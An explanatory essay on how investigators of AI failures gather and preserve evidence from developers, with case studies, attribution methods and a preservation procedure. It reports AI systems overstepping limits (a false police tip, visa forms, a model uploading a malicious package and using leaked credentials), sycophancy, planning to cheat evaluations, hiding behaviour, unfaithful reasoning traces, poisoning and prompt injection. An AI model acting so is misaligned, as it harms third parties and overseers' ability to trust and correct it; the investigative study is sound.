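# How investigators of AI failures can get evidence from developers

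## What is a safety investigation, and why does it depend on the developer?

A safety investigation is an inquiry into why an accident or failure happened, meant to prevent a repeat. The most familiar ones are in transport. After an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, works out the cause and recommends changes. It does not fine the airline or decide what anyone owes the families. In other industries, the same agency investigates and regulates, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for nuclear power plants. An investigating body is any organisation that does this kind of investigation, whether or not it can also punish.

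AI systems now fail in ways that call for safety investigations. They have filed official forms without being asked and broken into other companies' computers, as an OpenAI agent did at the AI platform Hugging Face. The company that built the system holds most of the evidence that could explain such a failure, so investigators are unlikely to learn much without its help.

### Four inquiries into one event

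On the night of 18 July 2026, during an automated test by the US company Anthropic, one of its Claude models sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police web form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit using forms. The tip went to spam, and Anthropic found out about it on 28 September.

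A safety investigator would ask why the model treated a live tip line as a place for sample text, why the instructions left a gap for forms, and why nobody noticed for ten weeks. Each answer points to a different repair. Others could investigate the same event for different purposes. A regulator would want to know whether the company broke a duty, such as a duty to report promptly, and what penalty fits. A prosecutor would want to know whether somebody committed a crime. Pennsylvania's law on false reports covers "a person" who knows that he has no information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026), so a prosecutor would presumably have to examine what the staff knew, rather than the model. A lawyer bringing a damages suit would try to show that the company caused a loss and could have foreseen it.

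All of them would ask for the transcript of the run, the instructions, the monitoring data, and the messages that engineers exchanged when they found the tip. Suppose one of those messages admits that the team had thought about forms and forgotten to exclude them. That message may be the most useful line in the file for the safety investigator, but it is probably also the one that would cost the company the most in a lawsuit. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, wrote that this problem grows as incident reports improve, because a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew also helps a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. A company that expects all four to read its records therefore has a reason to write less down.

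The inquiries also differ in how much proof and harm they require. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a safety investigator can recommend a change based on a probable cause. Safety investigators can also examine events in which nobody was harmed. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. As Hoefer explained, the guidance also covers near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not. A near miss is of little use to a plaintiff, but an investigator can learn from it which safeguard almost failed.

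### Who holds the evidence

The two kinds of organisation that matter most are the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, which puts an AI system to use, often by building on a developer's model. One company can be both, as Anthropic was in its own tests.

The evidence comes in a few basic kinds. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Training data is the material the model learned from, such as text, images, and practice tasks with scores. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. Deployment logs record a system in use, including its inputs and outputs, the reasoning traces that many models write out before they answer, and tool calls, which are requests to do something outside the conversation, such as run code or submit a form.

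Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on a developer's model, which it reaches over the internet. When a customer types a question into the bank's app, the bank's software adds its system prompt and some account details and sends everything to the developer's machines. The model there generates a reply, which may include a request to move money, and the bank's software carries out the request. Now suppose the money goes to the wrong place. The customer has a screenshot. The bank has the system prompt, the permissions it gave the assistant, and its own log of what it sent and received. The developer has the model's weights, the training data, the results of tests before release, any filters or extra instructions of its own, and whatever copy of the traffic it chose to keep. The bank may not know that the developer updated the model the week before, and the developer may not know that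 a transfer went wrong.

If the developer publishes the model's weights, the bank can run the model on its own machines, where it has the weights and all the logs. The developer still has the training data and the test results.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the field as a whole, that no single actor can see every sign of harm because the signs are spread across developers, cloud providers and the firms that build on the developers' models. The paper also counts organisational records as evidence, since risk registers, approvals and notes of design changes after release can show whether a management decision contributed to a failure. An investigator who collected only the model's weights and logs would miss this evidence.

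### The best-informed witness has the most to lose

The developer has an advantage because it holds the files and knows how to interpret them. A series of incidents at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much difference that knowledge can make.

Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner had built. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. On 30 July, Anthropic described three such incidents as closer to operational failures. It suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the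 simulation.

In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the proof was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model single tool outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

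An outsider with only the logs could easily have stopped at the July explanation, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the setting as simulated. Anthropic found that one of its own automated monitors, which reads such reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for the same reason. Going further required rerunning the same model many times under altered conditions. It also required access to the model's internal states, which provided only weak evidence, and to training records, in which the company looked for a root cause and found no definitive one. Having the weights makes experiments possible but doesn't by itself explain the failure, and the people who know which experiments to run mostly work for the developer.

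The same people work for the organisation with the most to lose. A finding that the model was at fault can lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers, and Anthropic was preparing that autumn to sell shares to the public. Its July explanation was also less damaging to the company than the later correction. That need not mean the company acted in bad faith. It blamed its hurry to disclose and its readiness to take the model's statements at face value, and it published the correction itself. But an investigating body cannot tell from outside whether a developer gave a mild first explanation out of haste or self-interest.

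The search for incidents also had to be corrected. Anthropic first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit evaluator that the company had engaged to investigate independently. The runs included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter selected, and found nothing else as serious. This is only one case, but preparing material for an outside investigator led the company to a break-in that its own review had missed.

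US transport investigators face the same conflict, but they still let the manufacturer take part. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. It admits companies with useful expertise to its investigations as parties, provided their representatives report to the NTSB and do not hold legal or litigation posts. The parties help establish the facts and check the factual report, but they take no part in the analysis.

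### The present default: the visa applications

When an AI system fails, the developer usually investigates. For example, on 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which sorted recent misbehaviour into four categories. One was submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

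The most striking case became public when a State Department official described it to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), who reported it in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The official said Anthropic had told the department the day before that a model under test had submitted 19 applications for non-immigrant visas in August and one in May, through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer later explained that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found and submitted the real one.

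The State Department could check some of this by looking up the twenty incomplete applications and confirming their dates and that no official had acted on them. But the count came from Anthropic, and the department would have had trouble recognising a twenty-first. To establish the cause, it would have needed evidence from Anthropic on whether the practice page really failed to load, what the instructions said about live websites, whether the model's reasoning showed any sign that it had registered the form as real, and why the May application went unnoticed until late September. Whether the model registered the form as real matters most for prevention. If it mistook the live form for the practice one, a sealed test environment would solve most of the problem. If it recognised a government form and carried on, the fault is in the model and would still be there when customers used it.

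Anthropic's general explanation for most of the October cases was persistence, a tendency to work around an obstacle when it would be sensible to stop. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It wrote that Claude seemed only to be producing example content in the police tip case and was not trying to mislead anyone. Bot Mutiny reported Anthropic's caveat that its view "may change with further analysis", and the reversal between July and September is a reason to take that caveat seriously.

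Public accounts disagreed even on simple facts. Police said that Anthropic had alerted them on 7 October, while Anthropic gave the date as 8 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, listed the White House among the organisations affected, although Anthropic had written only that it briefed the White House. These discrepancies are small, but a reader cannot settle them without the underlying records.

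The company deserves some credit for coming forward, since the main reporting laws might not have required it to. The definitions that Sidhu and colleagues collected from the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly concern serious harm or catastrophic risk, and twenty unprocessed forms probably meet neither standard. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called the disclosure encouraging and said it underlined the need for independent verification. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that notification was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues pointed out that its statement left the penalties unclear. The task force demanded prompt disclosure, remedies and cooperation with law enforcement, but it gave outside investigators no right to examine transcripts.

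### Five ways to depend on the developer less

An investigating body that does not want to rely on the developer's word has five options, which it can combine. It can use a legal order to compel the developer to hand over evidence. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a version of this in which a US government agency would have the authority to examine a system and its documents to find the cause of an incident. The investigating body can also ask to study weights or logs on the developer's premises or machines without taking copies away. It can bring the developer's engineers into the fact-finding under its own direction, as the NTSB does. It can hire independent experts who have no stake in the result. And it can rely on penalties for companies that destroy, withhold or distort evidence.

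None of these would obviously have worked alone in Anthropic's case. If an investigator had ordered the company in July to hand over every transcript in which Claude had internet access, it could have complied in good faith and still handed over an incomplete set, because it did not yet know about the rest. A penalty for concealment would not have helped, because nobody was concealing anything. Someone who knew the systems well enough to notice what was missing had to go through the records.

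## Which records show why an AI system failed?

Investigators need to know which records bear on which kinds of cause in order to notice when a record is missing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out a scheme for this, adapted from the "human factors" methods of aviation and other safety-critical industries. Those methods treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that can run from a company's working practices down to one person's slip.

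The scheme covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. System factors are causes that persist from one use of an agent to the next. They include its training data, the feedback it received in training, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts and passes its requests to tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's own visible mistakes, such as overlooking something, misunderstanding it, making a bad choice or carrying out a good one wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour, without assuming that models think as people do.

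The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits more than one category. The gap for forms in Anthropic's instructions is a contextual factor, and the model's use of a live tip line looks like an error of understanding. If training had made the model too eager to finish a task on whatever page it landed on, that would be a system factor. Each possibility sends the investigator to different records. Condensed, the list that Ezell and colleagues drew up looks like this:

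| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Yes | – | – |
| User prompts, and outside material such as web pages | – | Yes | – |
| Logs of the scaffolding | Yes | – | – |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model's responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log metadata, such as timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and artifacts such as scaffolding code | Yes | – | – |
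| Exact version and settings (mainly for reconstruction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model itself (mainly for reconstruction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool records: versions, permissions, state, errors | – | Yes | – |

The developer holds most of the records that concern only system factors, while the deployer or the user often holds the records on context. Evidence on cognitive errors is the scarcest, since no record on the list concerns those errors alone. The reasoning trace looks the most like an explanation, but the model itself wrote it.

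Ezell and colleagues tried the scheme on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information they could name a likely factor in every category, but they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden command for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Those two errors probably need different fixes. To find out which one occurred, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the change logs for Copilot's defences, but not the model's weights.

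### Three levels of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can reach. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. Grey-box access covers logs, system prompts, tool calls, configuration and any retrieval store, which is a collection of documents the system searches for material to add to the prompt. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. A developer usually has white-box access to its own model, and a deployer has grey-box access. A regulator who arrives after the event starts with black-box access and has to ask for more.

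According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an investigator with white-box access can explain in detail what caused a failure, and the findings can be reproduced. With grey-box access, an investigator can reconstruct part of what happened and name a probable cause. With black-box access, an investigator can describe what the system did but can say little with confidence about why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call these levels idealised, since an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without system prompts. They also say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a body of real investigations, so the confidence grades are expert judgments rather than measured error rates.

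### The adviser that recommended a fraud

Dehghantanha and Homayoun worked through a hypothetical case in which a financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. It has a system prompt, a retrieval store, the customers' past conversations and a tool that executes transactions after policy checks. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

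There are five plausible causes. Somebody may have poisoned the fine-tuning data (the smaller set of examples that adapts a finished model to a job) by planting examples that favour the product. Somebody may have corrupted an entry in the retrieval store. The assistant may have followed instructions hidden in text it read, which is called prompt injection. The provider may have updated the model. Or the rules on the transaction tool may have been too weak.

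The firm, which has grey-box access, compares the prompts, retrieved entries, tool calls and policy logs. It finds that the suspect retrieval entry alone does not reproduce the steering and that the policy checks ran as configured. The provider, which has white-box access, uses training-data attribution, a family of methods that score training examples by their contribution to an output, and links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the firm's finding as medium confidence and the provider's as high confidence.

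The regulator has only the reported outputs and version names, and the provider has already updated the model. The regulator builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the original's answers. It can use the surrogate to show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but not to tell whether the fault was in the model or in its input. It cannot rule out any of the five causes from outputs alone.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give findings on the poisoned data, the retrieval entry and the policy checks. The other entries in this comparison follow from which records each company would normally hold:

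| Possible cause | Deploying firm | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Cannot test it, and can only suspect it once other causes look unlikely | Can search the data, and can repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect examples |
| Corrupted retrieval entry | Can test the entry; here it did not reproduce the steering alone | Needs the firm's retrieval store |
| Prompt injection | Can search everything the assistant read, if the logs are complete | Needs the firm's logs |
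| Model update | Can compare dates, if the provider announced the update | Can run the old and new versions side by side |
| Weak tool authorisation | Can compare the rules with the transaction; here the checks ran as configured | Needs the firm's rules and policy logs |

The firm found that the policy checks ran as configured, but an unauthorised transaction still got through, so the configuration itself may have been wrong. Poisoned data would explain why the assistant favoured the product, but not why the tool let the assistant move a client's money. A safety investigator should probably report two failures, one for the provider to repair and one for the firm.

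Neither company could complete the table alone, and the regulator needs both to make any finding with more than low confidence. In the example, the provider incriminates itself, which a real provider might be more reluctant to do.

### What weights and training data can prove

How much confidence the provider's finding deserves depends on how well attribution works. The ideal test would delete one training example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changed. Nobody can afford to do that for every example, so the best-known methods, called influence functions, estimate the answer from the finished model:

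I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes when each weight changes slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves, and its inverse is used to estimate how removing z would shift the weights. A large positive score means the model would probably have been less likely to produce z′ without z. The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. H is also so large that researchers have to approximate it.

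Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions against known answers. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without every sentence they could find that had a chosen property. For test items that only the full model got right, influence functions pointed back to the removed sentences on average.

The ten highest-scoring sentences for a single output were much less dependable. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of them had the property, but for another at most 30% did, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with the other. Many of the sentences that lacked the property were still relevant, since a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". But an investigator who assumed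 that the top ten caused the output would often blame the wrong data, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame". Their models were small and of an old design, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Planted examples about one unusual product might also be easier to find than the sources of a common fact.

Other results are more favourable. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports strong agreement between a different attribution method and models retrained from scratch. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the sentences with the highest influence scores hurt a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time, even with small training sets. An outside body could not retrain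 a frontier model from scratch to settle one incident. In the adviser case, though, the provider could repeat just the fine-tuning, which takes far less computing. If the steering disappeared when the provider left out the suspect examples, that would be much better evidence than any influence score.

A developer could also exploit the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could pick the attribution method that supports a preferred claim and ignore negative results from others. An investigating body can guard against this by choosing the methods before anyone sees the results, but that may not be enough for a court. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019), which proposed the field, notes that US courts consider whether a technique has a known error rate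 and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. It would be hard to argue that attribution on a frontier model passes either test today.

White-box investigators have two other main methods. They can compare the suspect weights with those of a known good version, which can show that something changed but not, by itself, what the change does. They can also probe activations, the internal values that a model computes as it processes text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning. This revealed the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than questioning the model did. This result is encouraging for cases of suspected poisoning, although narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a fault that arose from training as a whole.

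Sheshadri and colleagues' own experiment gives less reason to insist on access to a model's internals. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with its best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text and needed no access to its internals. Tools that read or altered the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on those with the strongest training against confession. Sometimes the investigator failed to guess the hidden behaviour even when the internal evidence pointed to it.

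This evidence is only indirectly relevant to accidents. An accident investigator usually knows what the system did and wants to know why. The AI investigator in the study was also Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Still, even the tools that ignored the model's internals had to run the actual model, which a regulator with old transcripts and a surrogate model cannot do.

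### Reasoning traces and replays

An investigator without the model's weights relies on logs. The reasoning trace in a log often leaves out the cause of a failure, even though it reads like an explanation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that when reasoning models relied on a planted hint, their traces showed this less than 20% of the time.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also reports that models with a reasoning stage are more candid than those without one, but far from perfect. Their traces can omit a cause even when nobody has planted one. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its trace attributed the choice to the show's fame, and the researchers classified the case as one where the trace left out a cause.

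A trace can also look responsible while the model departs from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source texts. In 65.1% of a Claude model's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful answer. A reader without the original instruction would see only careful reasoning, so an investigator should never accept a trace without its prompt.

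Traces are still worth having. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as it probably does in many long agent tasks. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose trace contained an explicit plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. Such a plan is good evidence against the model. Innocent explanations are only weak evidence in its favour, as Anthropic found when it withdrew its July account of the Mythos 5 break-in. Ezell and colleagues also point to research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide the behaviour. Investigators therefore need to ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its traces before deciding how much weight to give a trace that shows no wrongdoing.

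When investigators rerun a system instead of relying on its records, it often takes a different course. Models generate their words partly at random. Turning the randomness setting down to zero does not fully solve this, because shared servers process requests in batches of varying size, and the batch slightly changes how numbers are rounded (*Causal Agent Replay*, 2026). The provider may also have updated the model, or may route the same request to a different one without telling the customer. Websites and retrieval stores change too. Even a matching log can be misleading. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed 71 failed agent runs and found a pair in which the same request got matching responses but had different effects on the database.

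Developers can avoid these problems by recording every response from the model and its tools and playing the recording back. *Chronicle* (2026) did this for six failures and reproduced each one identically 20 times. But full playback makes no new calls to the model, so it cannot show what the model would have done with a different prompt. To find that out, an investigator needs repeated live runs with one thing changed, as in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5. Enough runs will reveal a difference in rates despite random variation.

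Extra runs cannot make up for testing with the wrong model or documents. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a replay against changed live data tests something different from a replay against the original responses. In the adviser example, if the firm tested the suspect retrieval entry after the provider had updated the model and the entry did not reproduce the steering, that would be only weak evidence that the entry was not the cause. The firm would need proof of which model version it was testing.

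### Two causes in the developer's files

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt on the night of the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

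Users could see the flattery, but its likely cause was in how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and its account describes no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. An outside investigator would have wanted the list of changes, a record of how much each signal counted and, ideally, the results of such an experiment, because the model's weights would not have been much use without them.

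The failure also had an organisational cause. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Ezell and colleagues' three categories have no obvious place for a decision to release a model despite a warning, although the aviation taxonomy they cite has separate levels for supervision and the organisation. An investigator who followed only their table might never ask for the minutes of the release meeting.

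The failure of xAI's chatbot Grok had a simpler cause. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning.

Outsiders learned a surprising amount from outputs alone. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, asked Grok about a photograph from a dog show and received the same kind of answer (Newsday, 2025). Chatbot replies normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that somebody had hard-coded them. She could not have learned from the replies who did it or whether the company had approved. Nearly two days after the change, xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process.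 To check that, an investigator would need the prompt's edit history, the account that made the change and the review records, and would learn almost nothing more from the model's weights or training data.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, but a published prompt is not a record of what ran. In July 2025 xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a line in its system prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line did not appear in the published history. An investigator has to get the prompt from the deployment records.

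### When logs and prompts are enough

These cases suggest that an investigating body should request three kinds of "white-box access" separately: training records, use of the exact model, and inspection of its weights and activations. Training records are documents and data. The developer can let investigators run the model on its own machines. Inspecting the weights and activations goes further, but so far there is less evidence that it reveals causes than there is for the other two.

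When a failure follows a change, an investigator can start by testing all four combinations of the old and new models and prompts. The Grok failure should have appeared with the new prompt on either model, and the GPT-4o failure with the new model under either prompt. A failure could also appear only when the new model and new prompt are combined. Testing a new prompt alone would be a mistake, because a prompt edit can reduce a failure that the prompt did not cause, as OpenAI's emergency edit did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. The comparison requires both prompts and the ability to run both models, but nobody outside the company needs a copy of the weights.

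If the failure recurs with the same prompt or input even when the model is changed, then logs, prompts and edit histories should usually be enough to identify the cause. Most failures caused by prompt injections, faulty tools and badly chosen permissions are of this kind, and a deployer may hold enough of the evidence to investigate them without the developer. If the failure recurs with the same model even when the prompt and input are changed, the investigator needs the training change log and the test results. When several training changes could still be the cause, as happened at OpenAI, retraining without each of them is probably the only way to separate their effects, and only the developer can do that at a reasonable cost.

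Many incidents follow no obvious change. One example is Anthropic's visa applications, where the important question was whether the model had recognised that the government form was real. An investigator could test this as Anthropic tested Mythos 5, by making the signs that the form was real stronger or weaker. The investigator would need complete logs and the original model, with a trace as supporting evidence.

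Investigators have the most reason to demand direct examination of the weights when somebody may have planted a behaviour, when the model may have a hidden one, or when the training records are missing or hard to believe. The adviser case qualifies because of the suspected poisoning. Even there, the regulator should first ask to run the original model and see the fine-tuning data. It should ask on the first day because providers may replace the model, as this one did before the regulator came to examine it.

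## How can evidence be kept until investigators arrive?

Some of the evidence about an AI failure disappears within a second, while some can sit in the developer's archives for years. Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins have a guideline for this problem, RFC 3227, which advises them to collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapted it to AI systems by ranking nine kinds of evidence in what they call an order of volatility:

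| Evidence, most short-lived first | What it contains | Chances of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's internal values as its chips process a request | Very poor, since new work overwrites it within or between requests |
| 2. Assembled context window | Everything the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | Good if the operator logs it, otherwise usually none |
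| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | Requests, responses and outgoing tool calls | Good only if somebody was recording at the time |
| 4. Host memory | The running state of the serving software and agent framework | Possible in principle, but current tools read AI frameworks poorly |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Good, if the logs exist |
| 6. Retrieval store | The documents the system searches | Good, but the contents keep changing |
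| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved records of the agent's actions, and what it has accumulated | Depends on whether the agent's software saves them |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model, and saved copies of it | Good for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and process that produced the model | Good for the developer |

The evidence that lasts longest is often the most useful for finding a cause, but the developer usually holds it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the volatility-reachability inversion. In their financial adviser example, the firm could copy its logs but could not reach the poisoned fine-tuning data.

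Losing the accelerator memory matters less than its place in the ranking suggests, because an investigator with the exact weights and text can rerun the model and recompute the internal values, apart from small rounding differences. The context window is probably the most important thing to record in advance. If the firm did not save what the assistant read before it recommended the fraudulent product, investigators cannot recover that text from the weights.

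Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, however valuable the durable evidence is. That order makes sense for copying evidence, which takes time and staff. But asking the developer to keep a checkpoint takes only a letter, and the investigator should send it on the first day, because the checkpoint lasts only as long as the developer chooses to keep it.

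### How evidence disappears

Evidence is probably most often lost through routine deletion. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a company blog post, gives 30 days as OpenAI's published default retention period for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Some failures take longer than that to notice. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript of the false tip to the Philadelphia police would have been deleted six weeks before Anthropic knew to look for it.

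Some customers arrange with the developer for zero data retention, which *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes as the provider not storing prompts and outputs after processing, with exceptions that vary by provider and service. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this, but the customer's own log then becomes the only record of what happened. Darinor recommends building that log in the software around the model, which handles every assembled context before the model receives it and every tool call before it takes effect, and saving it where the agent cannot rewrite it. Even a complete log of this kind would lack any filters or instructions that the developer added on its side.

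The model itself can also change. A user who complained about a conversation from the week of GPT-4o's sycophancy could have been using any of several combinations of model and system prompt, all under the same name. If a developer doesn't announce such changes, an outsider may unknowingly test the wrong model. Developers also retire old models. An investigator can still test a retired model if the developer has kept the weights and software that can run them, but a regulator with only a public account can't.

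System prompts are the easiest part of an AI system to change, and a change may leave no public trace. For example, a line is missing from xAI's published history of Grok's prompts.

People responding to an incident can destroy evidence even when they do their jobs properly. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on control incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* recommends running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible and building ways to terminate them rapidly. Both are good safety advice, but discarding a machine after a run also destroys any data the developer has not exported, and terminating an agent wipes its working memory. Developers can avoid most of the loss by sending logs to separate storage throughout the run and, when it is safe, pausing an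 agent and copying its state before terminating it.

### A preservation procedure

Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that AI forensics has no mature standards, so an investigating body has to assemble a procedure from their suggestions and from ordinary digital forensics. One possible procedure follows.

1. Send a notice to preserve. The investigating body writes to the developer, the deployer and any cloud host or tool supplier, and asks each of them to suspend automatic deletion. The notice should name the accounts, model versions and dates concerned, and it should cover release approvals and staff messages as well as technical records. The dates should start well before the first known failure, since Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed a break-in from months earlier. Whether the recipients must obey depends on the body's legal powers.

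2. Freeze the logs and configuration. Each company copies its logs to storage that nobody can overwrite. It also takes dated snapshots of whatever keeps changing, such as the system prompt, the retrieval store, the agent's memory, the tool permissions and the rules that route requests to models. It should record which time zone each log uses, because a difference of a few hours can reverse the apparent order of events.

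3. Hash and sign the weights. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. If anyone changes even one bit of the file, the hash will almost certainly be different, but nobody can work out the file from the hash. The developer can therefore give investigators the hash on the first day without giving them the model. It adds a digital signature, which proves who vouched for the hash. The developer should hash the files that actually served customers, since companies often run a compressed copy of a model instead of the original. It should do the same for the fine-tuning data.

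4. Start a change log. The developer will want to repair the fault, and it usually should. For every change after the incident, it records what changed, who approved it, when and why, and it keeps the version from before the change.

5. Keep a custody record. Everyone who receives a piece of evidence writes down when they received it, from whom and what they did with it, and checks that the hash still matches. Analysts work on copies.

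The investigators need their own copy of the hashes. If only the developer has them, it could alter a file and compute a new hash, and nobody outside would notice.

A snapshot preserves the system only as it was when the snapshot was taken, and hashing can't fix that. If someone planted a document in the financial adviser's retrieval store and removed it before the firm froze the store, the snapshot would be authentic but wouldn't contain the document. The firm would need earlier backups, or logs of what the assistant had retrieved each time.

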